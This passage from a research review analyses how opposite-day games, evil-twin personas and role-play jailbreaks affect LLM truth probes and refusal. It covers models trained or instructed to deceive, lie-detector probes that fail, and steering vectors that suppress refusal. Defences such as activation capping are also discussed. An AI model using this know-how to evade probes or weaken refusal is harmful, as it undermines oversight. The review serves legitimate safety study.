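Each type would also need several wordings. If a probe trained on one opposite game has an AUROC of 0.95 on a reworded game and 0.6 on an evil twin, the sceptic has a strong case. If its AUROC is 0.6 on both, the probe has learned the wording, so its failure on the evil twin is no evidence of a separate mechanism. Many of the attacks that Kirch and colleagues used are fixed templates, so their held-out test can't distinguish these two outcomes.

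## Does the representation of truth flip?

The views first differ on what happens to the true answer when a framing reverses the rule. The fourth view predicts that the representation of truth flips, while the third, applied to facts instead of harm, predicts that it stays in place. The character view is compatible with either outcome, since a model might play a liar who knows the truth or someone who believes the false answer. The suppression view makes no prediction about harmless quiz questions.

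Lampinen and colleagues caution that their probe, which appeared to show a clear flip on opposite day, may have been tracking the answer the game required instead of the truth. Jayabahu shows that the same doubt applies to any truth probe trained only on conversations that call for true answers.

### One probe with two possible meanings

In Jayabahu's game, a system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It replies with a letter that stands for the value. The prompt assigns these letters at random on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular symbol.

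When an ally asks, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. Training a truth probe on ally trials therefore uses the same activations and labels as training a prescribed-answer probe, and produces the same probe. Testing it on more ally trials won't reveal whether it tracks truth or the prescribed answer, because the labels agree there too. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

When a rival asks, the two labels are always opposite. Here are two rival trials with invented probe scores:

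| Rival trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A truth probe should score A above B, because the true bit is 1 in A and 0 in B. This probe does the reverse, so its AUROC for truth is 0. A prescribed-answer probe should score B above A, so the same scores give an AUROC of 1 for the prescribed answer. Swapping the scores would swap the AUROCs, and a tie would make both 0.5.

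With more trials, the AUROC is the average of this comparison over every pair that contains one trial with each bit. Each pair counts towards one reading or the other, so

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials has an AUROC of 0.9 when scored as a probe for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model represents, and nothing in the probe's training data makes "truth probe" the correct description.

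To find out whether the true bit was still there, Jayabahu trained a second probe on both ally and rival trials, labelled with the true bit. The table shows each probe's AUROC for truth on new rival trials, at the model's final layer. Some models learned to deceive rivals through rewards in training, and others followed an instruction to do so.

| Model | Source of the deception | False answers to rivals | Probe from ally trials | Probe from both |
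|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. The second probe ranked every trial correctly from the same activations, so the figure of 0.006 alone does not show that the model had come to represent truth backwards.

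The last two rows show that aliasing doesn't force a probe to reverse. Those models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so they were wrong about half the time. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the ordinary probe kept tracking the truth fairly well. A probe may reverse only when the model's own answers do. Jayabahu can't separate the prescribed answer from the answer the model is about to give, because the two are identical when a model plays the game perfectly.

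The reversal also came late in the network. In the reward-trained Gemma, the ordinary probe still detected the truth correctly at layer 16 of 42 and began to fail only around layers 24 to 26. This would make sense if the middle layers represent the fact and the later ones increasingly represent the reply.

### How much the second probe shows

The second probe had the advantage of learning from about twice as many examples as the first, including some labelled rival trials. The result shows that the true bit is recoverable, but Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

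A linear probe that recovers the true bit cannot be doing so only by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's identity. The probe gives each input one fixed weight, but the weight on the prescribed answer would have to be positive when an ally asks and negative when a rival does. The activations must therefore contain something more that the probe can use.

That something could be a copy of the prompt, since the system prompt states the bit outright and the model may just carry it forward. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result. It matters a good deal for opposite day, where the model has to supply facts itself, such as whether sound can cross a vacuum, because the answer isn't given in the conversation.

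A harder version of the game comes closer to this. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule that sets the bit according to which is longer, so the model has to work out the bit. When Gemma 2 9B was instructed to deceive rivals, the second probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas with a stated bit it had succeeded by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting something the model had computed. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version. Gemma gave false answers on only 54.5% of rival trials in a repeat of its experiment, and three attempts to train the behaviour with rewards failed. The experiments therefore lack the most important case, a model that infers the truth and then consistently reports the opposite.

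The probe also can't show that the model uses the bit. When Jayabahu added the second probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. A stronger push on Qwen 2.5 14B produced more truthful answers on trials where the bit was 1. But the push was in the same direction on every trial, so it may only have made the model favour the answer that is truthful when the bit is 1.

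Researchers who train a new probe for each wording of a framing may also mistake differences between probes for differences between wordings. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, including one reference version, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. On the other 14, probes trained on each version's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which could suggest that some wordings flip the representation and others don't. But a single probe, trained on the reference version and used without retraining, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On the wording with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. Comparisons of opposite games could have the same problem if a new probe is trained for each game.

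An earlier report of a flip has a related ambiguity. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge factual statements incorrectly, which is very close to an opposite game. On simple statements, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97.3% to 10.3%. (Mistral 7B mostly didn't follow the instruction and stayed at 92.2%.) They trained separate probes for each instruction to predict whether Llama and Gemma 2 9B would output "True" or "False", and these worked under both honest and dishonest instructions. A probe trained on the dishonest instruction could predict the reversed output by reversing its weights if the representation of truth had stayed the same, or by keeping them if the representation had flipped with the output. Long and colleagues favour the first explanation, in which the factual signal remains and later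 layers produce the opposite word, but they acknowledge that their probes can't prove it.

Training probes on several contexts doesn't by itself show whether the representation flips, because the result depends on how the researcher labels those contexts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and supplied true and false statements for it to make. Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these statements. A clean reversal would have produced an extreme score, as it did in Jayabahu's game. Here the framing seems to have blurred the distinction between true and false along the probes' directions rather than reversed it.

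Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all of their data sets, and it did well on every one. But they count a true statement from the pretend liar as a lie, because the user expects a false one. In that setting their probe follows the prescribed answer, whereas Jayabahu's follows the true bit. Both probes succeed, which suggests that a model holds both kinds of information and that a researcher with labels for every context can find either. This fits Ying and colleagues' broader argument that directions of different generality coexist and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't rule out a general direction.

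### Characters who deny the facts

For facts that a model has to recall, the best evidence comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests 15 "anti-factual" personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, using prompts that describe the character but don't say how to answer. Each persona answered about 100 yes/no questions in a short sentence each, all on points where its beliefs conflict with reality, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun once a year. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses.

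In the raw data, false answers always follow a persona prompt and true answers never do, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore ran a second test with both true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that the flat-earther persona, for example, sometimes says that the Earth is round.

They also built three tests around properties that usually accompany truth. In each test, the false answer has the property and the true one lacks it:

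- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct number appears in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones.

The researchers tested eight earlier probes, along with a version of one that they had adapted to chat conversations. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with a score near 0 meaning that the probe consistently prefers the false answer:

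| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
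| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes seemed to work reasonably well until both answers came after the same prompt. On the compliance test, all but one scored the false answer higher, and the exception did so in some of the other tests. A requirement about brackets has nothing to do with truth, so these probes were evidently responding to whether the model had followed its instructions. Jayabahu describes much the same confusion in probes that other researchers had built to detect lies.

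The researchers trained the new probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and on yes/no questions with an instruction that forces the wrong answer. They labelled every answer by whether it was factually correct. The forced answers accounted for most of the improvement. Adding them to the training data for the adapted probe in the first row, without any new topics, raised its score on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000 and its score under the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975.

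The perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues chose the training data to remove those confusions. The persona results are more informative, because no personas appeared in the training data. Even while Llama plays a flat-earther, it has a direction along which "the Earth is round" scores as true. This is strong evidence that adopting a character doesn't reverse everything in the model that distinguishes true answers from false ones.

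The result held in the other models, with AUROCs of 0.900 for Gemma 3 and 0.988 for Gemma 4 under the shared persona prompt. The new probe was least reliable on characters from fictional worlds. For a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, its AUROC on Gemma 3 was only 0.693. The researchers suggest that pre-training text describes such worlds at length, so facts about them become entangled with facts about ours. If so, the result may not carry over to a universe a user has just made up, because no pre-training text describes it.

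Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. On Llama, the same probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt instead, so moving an answer to a new context did not alone cause the low score.

The new probe has its own ambiguity. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say, so they kept only questions that it answers correctly. In these data, the truth and the Assistant's opinion are therefore always the same. The surviving direction could represent what is true or what the Assistant would say, even when another character is speaking. Only questions that the Assistant gets wrong could separate the two, and the study had to exclude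 them.

### Role play compared with emergent misalignment

Von Klinski and colleagues asked whether a probe could still rank true answers above false ones, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far individual false claims move towards the true side. Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 personas, ten historical figures and five typical people of the same periods. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, and 120 that the person would have rejected.

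To compare models, they rescaled each probe so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. A claim that moves from 0.2 to 0.5 has shifted by 0.3, and one that the model comes to represent as an ordinary truth ends up near 1. The table gives the average shifts in Llama 3.3 70B, and how often the model stood by a false claim when a user challenged it:

| Training | False claims measured | Shift | Claims defended |
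|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in a persona's voice | Beliefs of the persona's time | +0.05 | 14.2% |
| More extensive character training | Beliefs of the persona's time | +0.124 | 62.3% |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | Claims denying atrocities or praising those responsible | +0.28 | 56% |

After persona fine-tuning, false beliefs from the persona's period still scored only 0.43. When challenged, the fine-tuned models often retracted a claim while staying in character.

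Prompting alone had a similarly limited effect. A persona prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but for all 15 personas it lowered them less for falsehoods the person would have believed than for those the person would have rejected. A separate probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model can evidently represent that Darwin would agree with a claim without representing the claim as true.

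The comparison with emergent misalignment is inexact because the shifts of +0.05 and +0.28 come from different sets of claims, and the 56% covers a wider set than the +0.28. Different amounts of training don't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers trained a persona and a misaligned model on 7,049 examples each, the persona shifted by +0.17 and the misaligned model by +0.44.

Retraining the probe, which was a problem in Jayabahu's experiments, does not explain the shift either. Emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction considerably, to a cosine of 0.58 with the original, while persona fine-tuning left it at about 0.97. But when Sturgeon and colleagues used the original probe on the misaligned model, the shift for claims that deny atrocities grew from +0.29 to +0.48.

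Even this larger change was far from a general flip, since false statements about ordinary facts moved by only +0.01 in the misaligned Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role play selects a character the model already has, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes how the model represents the world. Inverted-norm framings are prompts, so on this evidence they should leave the representation of truth mostly intact.

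### Why opposite day seems to disagree

That conclusion appears to conflict with opposite day, where the first probe reversed completely. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Position of the statement | Token read | Probe's training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite day, first probe | Model's turn | "Yes" or "No" | Ordinary conversations | Reverses |
| Opposite day, refitted probe | Model's turn | "Yes" or "No" | Ordinary and opposite-day conversations | Still separates true from false |
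| Historical figures | User's turn | Last token of the statement | Plain statements outside any chat | Period beliefs move little |
| Anti-factual personas, new probe | Model's turn | End of the turn | Statements in a chat, plus forced wrong answers | Still separates true from false |

A rule of opposites governs what the model says, so it doesn't make a user's statement that the Earth orbits the Sun a right or wrong answer. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer therefore probably wouldn't reverse on that statement. However, the statement's position can't fully explain why the historical figures produced such small shifts, because moving the claims to the model's turn changed little.

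The choice of token matters too. The word "Yes" is true or false only in relation to a question, and it is also the model's next move in the game, so activations at that token plausibly mix the truth of the answer with the choice of move. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe trained on plain statements under the shared persona prompt. Its AUROC was 0.607 when they read it at the last token of the reply's text, and 0.898 when they trained and read it at the token that ends the turn. The layer may also have contributed to the lower score, which came from a probe at layer 18. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their own plain-text probe worked well on chat conversations at layer 56 of the same model but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30.

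But changing the token barely helped on the compliance test, where the AUROC rose only from 0.070 to 0.164. Putting the training statements in a chat format didn't help either. The probe stopped scoring the obedient answer higher only when its training data included forced wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues did something very similar when they refitted their direction on opposite-day conversations. The first probe's reversal therefore most likely reflects its training data.

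Lampinen and colleagues' refitted direction still doesn't fit, because it reversed on questions about chakras after the long conversation that praised chakras' powers. Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data had removed one confound, but others may have remained. In that conversation, the false answer was also the more likely continuation and the one the current character believed. However, von Klinski and colleagues' new probe passed tests for both of these confounds after similar training.

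The length of the conversation could be responsible, since von Klinski and colleagues used only single exchanges. Sturgeon and colleagues tried longer prompts, with up to 32 answers in a historical figure's voice, and also found little change. But those answers were biographical and didn't assert the false claims that the probe then measured. A model that has repeatedly argued for a claim may represent it differently from one that has only taken on a character who believes it. Someone could test this by applying the new probe to the chakras conversation, since that conversation and the anti-factual personas both used Gemma 3 27B.

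### Whether the same holds for value

So far, only representations of factual truth have stayed intact under a framing. The fourth view also concerns value, and jailbreaks depend on that part of it. The main evidence that representations of value flip is that the "ethics" direction reversed on opposite day and that Gilg and colleagues' preference probe scored harmful tasks above benign ones under an evil persona.

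Aliasing affects both the factuality and ethics directions. In an ordinary conversation, the ethical answer is also the prescribed one, so a probe trained on such conversations could be tracking either. Lampinen and colleagues refitted their factuality direction to address this problem, but they don't report doing the same for ethics. A refitted ethics direction might have remained stable, as the factuality direction did.

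The preference probe has a similar problem, because it was trained on the Assistant's choices, and the Assistant normally chooses what its training favours. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on several personas together to look for a direction that stays the same across characters, and found no clear sign of one. This doesn't supply the missing control, because each persona's examples were labelled with that persona's own preferences. A harmful task could count as attractive under the evil persona and unattractive under the Assistant. Training on such labels doesn't reward a probe for learning a fixed standard of harm, even if the model has one.

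Other results are suggestive at best. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual truth also worked on ethical statements, and vice versa, which supports the idea of a common scale in ordinary settings. But they tested the pretended liar only on factual statements, so it's unclear whether ethical ones would have behaved the same way. In the emergently misaligned Llama that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, claims that praise those responsible for atrocities moved by +0.27, but general endorsements of violence moved by only +0.03 and endorsements of crime by +0.07. So even this broadly misaligned model doesn't seem to have swapped good and bad throughout.

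The role-play study behind the third view comes closer to a control for harm because the contrast between harmful and harmless requests largely persisted under its framings. However, none of those framings declared harm to be good.

A proper equivalent would train a probe on harmful and harmless tasks under both the Assistant and several villains, then test it on a villain it hadn't seen. As with the anti-factual personas, harmful and harmless replies would have to follow the same prompt. The labels would always follow ordinary standards and would need to come from human judgements of harm, because a probe trained on the Assistant's refusals might succeed by learning only what the Assistant would decline.

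## Does the character decide whether refusal is expressed?

The first two views would describe two steps of the same mechanism if a model's character controlled whether it refused. The framing would change the character, and the new character would suppress refusal. A study of either step would then support the view that focuses on that step. If this account is right, the change of character causes the loss of refusal, and reversing the change should restore refusal.

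Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They extracted a persona vector for a trait they call "compliant", using two sets of system prompts. One set told the model to answer every question fully and directly, and the other told it to withhold information, lecture the user or refuse. They added the vector at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

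The "compliant" vector may represent a policy on answering more than a kind of person, because both sets of prompts are about whether to answer. Compliance also differs from evil, since an evil twin wants to do harm and a compliant expert only gives users what they ask for. Zhong and Li extracted an evil vector too, but they used it only to check that steering changes a model's tone, and ran the refusal tests with the compliant vector alone.

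The models also gave less harmful help than the fall in refusals suggests. A reply counted as a refusal if its first 500 characters contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Of the steered Llama's replies, 42.2% had no such phrase and were rated harmful by at least one of two automated judges. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and Zhong and Li call these "degenerate", meaning typically incoherent or off topic. Some of them may have been harmless answers that lacked a stock phrase, since 25.9% of Qwen's replies were in this category without any steering. The steered models answered all 50 benign test questions coherently, so the vector didn't make their output incoherent in general.

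A more serious gap is that none of the 11 test conditions adds a random vector of the same length. This control matters because steering towards other traits can also weaken refusal. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered the same Llama model towards corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. None of these traits is about answering harmful questions, yet the average success rate of seven types of attack, including plain requests, rose from 1.5% to 12.5%. The compliant vector has a much larger effect, but some of that effect may not be specific to compliance.

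### What the cosines rule out

If the compliant vector were just the refusal direction reversed, steering with it would be another way of subtracting refusal, and the character would add nothing to the explanation. Zhong and Li therefore compared the directions at layer 20:

| Directions compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
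| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

All the cosines with a random direction were within 0.05 of zero. The compliant vector is not the refusal direction reversed, which would give a cosine of −1. Removing the part of the compliant vector along the refusal direction would leave about 98% of its length in Llama and 96% in Qwen.

Zhong and Li conclude that direct cancellation can't explain the lost refusals. The cosines don't establish this, because a cosine ignores length, and a long vector can cancel refusal even if most of it points elsewhere. Suppose that harmful requests average 4 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 1, as in the example at the start of this report. Adding a vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.18 moves a request by −3.6 along that direction, which takes the average harmful request to 0.4, below the harmless average.

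Experiments with other steering vectors suggest that this small component matters but isn't the main cause. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. In the five larger models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how it changed the success of a simple jailbreak. But removing the refusal component from the vectors reduced their average effect by only about 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has more than one dimension, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. The second explanation is plausible because Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers.

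To find which part of a steering vector weakens refusal, Li and Kasneci trained a single direction whose removal from the vector would restore refusal, preserve the steered trait and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. On Llama, removing the standard refusal direction lowered the average attack success rate only from 12.5% to 10.8%, but removing the trained direction lowered it to 2.3%. So a trait vector can weaken refusal mostly through something other than the standard refusal direction. On Qwen 2.5 7B, attacks succeeded less often with the edited vectors than without steering, so the edit there must have strengthened refusal and not only removed a cause of harm. The same experiment on the compliant vector would show how much of its effect depends on direct cancellation, but Zhong and Li didn't steer with an edited version.

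The cosines with the Assistant Axis fit poorly with a simple version of the character view, in which models stop refusing because they stop being the Assistant. If that were right, the compliant vector should point away from the Assistant and the refusal direction towards it. Both cosines have the opposite sign, though both are small. A model can apparently become more compliant without becoming less like the Assistant, which makes sense because the Assistant's main trait is answering questions. However, Zhong and Li computed the axis from replies and the other two directions from the end of the prompt, and directions from different tokens may look less related than they are.

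### Adding the character and taking it away

Zhong and Li tested whether the lost refusals depended on the compliant direction by adding the vector at layer 20 and then ablating its direction at a single layer, which they call a knockout. In this table, "harmful" means that the reply contained no refusal phrase and a judge rated it harmful.

| Condition | Llama refused | Llama harmful | Qwen refused | Qwen harmful |
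|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 69.0% | 5.1% |
| Vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 31.9% | 30.0% |
| Added, knockout at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Added, knockout at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% | 6.4% |
| Added, knockout at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 75.7% | 12.8% |
| Added, knockout at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 38.3% | 27.8% |
| Added, random knockout at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 32.3% | 30.4% |

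The most striking recovery, at layer 20, is the least informative. The knockout follows the addition immediately, before any other layer has read the result. If x is the ordinary activation, v̂ the compliant direction with length 1, and s the amount added, the two steps give

(x + s v̂) − ((x + s v̂) · v̂) v̂ = x − (x · v̂) v̂

The knockout deletes the steering regardless of its amount s, leaving an unsteered model with its own small component along v̂ removed. The 96.8% result shows that Llama can refuse normally without that component. It can't show how the compliant vector suppresses refusal, because the vector never reached a later layer. The failure at layer 18 is also unsurprising, because there is nothing to remove at that point.

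The later knockouts are a real test because, by layer 22, two more layers have read the steered activations and could have passed the effect on to other directions, which the knockout doesn't remove. The layer-22 knockout still restored 88% of the refusals Llama had lost, and Qwen refused slightly more often than without steering. A random knockout at the same layer did almost nothing. At layer 24, the knockout restored only about half of the lost refusals in Llama and 17% in Qwen. The vector therefore seems to have much of its lasting effect on refusal in layers 23 and 24.

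Zhong and Li interpret these results as a gate: the model computes refusal as usual, and the character then controls, in the late layers, whether refusal reaches the reply. The timing fits their account, but the experiment's design guaranteed part of it. A vector added at layer 20 can't change anything the model computed from the prompt in the first 19 layers, so the suppression had to happen late. An evil-twin prompt is present from the first layer and could weaken refusal while it is still forming.

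Their second argument for the gate comes from adding the refusal direction back. Adding it at layer 14, before the compliant vector, left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it afterwards, at layers 22 and 24, raised the rate to 65.5%. The early addition seems to have caused a problem of its own, so this difference is weaker evidence than it first appears that the character blocks a refusal signal from earlier layers. With the compliant direction removed at layer 22, adding refusal early lowered Llama's refusal rate from 85.9% to 31.9%. The replies produced with the compliant vector in place and refusal added early were also odd. One judge rated 98.1% of them unsafe, but another gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much harmful information they contained.

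The late addition has a different weakness, because adding the refusal direction apparently restored the wording of a refusal in some replies without making them safe. One judge rated 53.7% of the replies unsafe, so at least 19% of the replies must have contained a refusal phrase and still been rated unsafe. Zhong and Li acknowledge the problem with early addition and base their claim on the knockouts.

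### Role play in models with and without attention

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, by Bosco and Srinivasan, is closer to the framings in this report because its character comes from a prompt. The results given under the first view, for strengthening refusal and suppressing the wrapper's persona direction, came from Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

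Bosco and Srinivasan also ran the test on Mistral 7B, an ordinary transformer, with a stronger attack built on a Machiavellian persona like AIM. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba, role play | Mistral, Machiavellian persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

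When the researchers left refusal alone, suppressing the persona lowered attack success by only one or two points. Once they had strengthened refusal, suppressing the persona lowered it by another 20.5 points in Falcon-Mamba and 72 in Mistral. If the character were simply blocking an otherwise intact refusal, removing the character should have been enough, as it largely was for the steered vector at layer 22. Here the models still complied, so the wrapper must also weaken refusal in some other way, or affect the character in ways that a single average direction misses.

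The replies may help explain why strengthening refusal wasn't enough either. In a related test that strengthened refusal at several layers of Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, up from 13. In 28 replies, the model gave a disclaimer and then explicitly complied. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the persona, still in the prompt, pulls the model back into character as it writes. A persona could therefore affect refusal throughout the reply, and a measurement at the assistant-start tokens would miss some of that effect.

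The two-direction repair doesn't work in every case. It lowered the original role-play attack's success rate on Mistral only from 86.0% to 51.0%. It also failed on RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design. On Llama 3.1 8B, there was almost nothing to repair because the stronger persona attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time.

The angle between the persona and refusal directions also varies between models. Their cosine was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 in RWKV-6, but between +0.52 and +0.76 across the two attacks in the residual streams of Llama and Mistral. When Bosco and Srinivasan measured both directions in the output of the attention layer, before the model adds it to the residual stream, the cosines were between −0.11 and +0.17. The contrast therefore depends on where the directions are measured as well as on the architecture.

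This affects whether a repair can work. If an experimenter adds an amount a of refusal and then removes everything along a persona direction with cosine c, the amount of refusal left from the push is

a × (1 − c²)

With Mistral's residual-stream cosine of 0.76, a push of 10 shrinks to about 4.2. With its attention-output cosine of −0.02, almost all of the push remains. The combined repair reduced the Machiavellian attack's success rate to 5.0% when it used the attention output, but left it at 100% when it used the residual stream.

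The positive cosines also seem to contradict Zhong and Li, who found a negative cosine in the residual stream of the same Llama model. The two studies define a persona direction differently. One contrasts instructions to answer with instructions to withhold, and the other contrasts a harmful request inside a wrapper with the same request outside it. The second contrast includes everything the wrapper adds, and the model may represent a jailbreak template itself as harmful. Bosco and Srinivasan found that probes trained on plain requests flagged every benign prompt inside such a template, in both transformers. This can't fully explain the positive cosines, because a similar probe also flagged 78% of wrapped benign prompts in Falcon-Mamba, where the cosine is negative.

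### Characters that come from a prompt

In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, steering the character by adding a compliant vector at layer 20 can stop the model from refusing most of what it would otherwise refuse, and removing the vector within two layers largely restores refusal. It is unclear whether a prompt that describes a character affects refusal through the same mechanism, because none of these studies removes the compliant direction while a model is playing a prompted character.

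The closest test with an evil character is the steering experiment by Gilg and colleagues. With the evil prompt alone, Gemma 3 27B complied with none of the harmful requests, perhaps because it sometimes declined to play the character. It began to comply only under steering. Lu and colleagues started from persona prompts that did elicit harmful answers, but steering back towards the Assistant mostly turned those answers into harmless ones and produced few extra refusals. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, adding a persona to a prompt that already had a scenario and closing instructions made only a modest difference.

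A direct test would start with evil-twin prompts that get Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests. If these prompts work through the gate that Zhong and Li propose, they should shift activations along the compliant direction by the later layers, and shift them further than failed prompts do. Knocking out that direction at layer 22 should then make the model refuse harmful requests again while still answering their harmless counterparts. Repeating the knockout under an opposite-day game would show whether a rule without a character also uses the gate.

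## Does one repair stop every framing?

Defences offer another way to compare the views. If opposite-day games, evil twins and invented universes share a cause, a repair aimed at that cause should stop all of them and leave harmless role play alone. If their causes differ, a repair aimed at one should fail on the others. Researchers have built defences that roughly match three of the views, but they were trying to make models safer, not to compare the framings, so the attacks they chose leave gaps in the comparison.

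### Keeping the model near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues designed activation capping, which rests on the view that framings change the character. It leaves the model alone unless an activation falls too far from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. If v̂ is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed, the edit is

x′ = x − min(x · v̂ − τ, 0) v̂

Suppose that v̂ is (1, 0) and τ is 2. An activation of (3, 3) has a projection of 3, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. An activation of (0.5, 3) has a projection 1.5 below τ, so the edit moves it to (2, 3). Ordinary steering would have moved both activations.

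To choose τ, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 replies, from the Assistant and from role-played characters, onto the axis. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as thresholds, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping helped only when they applied it to several layers at once, so they also searched for the best block of adjacent layers, which was 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

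How much the cap would affect role play depends on which end of the axis Lu and colleagues counted the 25th percentile from. If they counted from the end farthest from the Assistant, the cap would leave three quarters of the sampled replies unchanged, including many in character. But they also report that the average Assistant reply falls at about the same percentile, which is hard to reconcile with the Assistant's place near one end of the axis. If they counted from the Assistant end, the cap would alter most role-played replies.

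On 1,100 persona attacks, the best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Most of these attacks work on an uncapped model, so roughly 26% to 35% would still succeed. Scores didn't fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the settings using these same tests, so results on new attacks might be somewhat worse.

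In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading. With the cap, Qwen still took the role but suggested ethical alternatives or refused. Without the cap, Qwen drifted back towards the Assistant after the user asked for ordinary explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. This fits the character view, but the change in request could also explain the refusals.

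Lu and colleagues didn't test the cap on fiction or harmless role play. It may impair these somewhat, because requests for a particular authorial voice also move models away from the Assistant, and the cap would act on those shifts too. It would also affect angel and demon personas similarly, since they are about equally far from the Assistant.

Steering experiments give similar evidence. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is most active at the start of the assistant's reply. Steering against it produced answers that GPT-5 judged "creative, abstract, and whimsical", while steering towards it made the answers clear and neutral. *Many Are My Names* reports that features for narrative and for the Assistant push a model in opposite directions along a similar axis. A cap intervenes less often than constant steering, so it may damage fiction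 less.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

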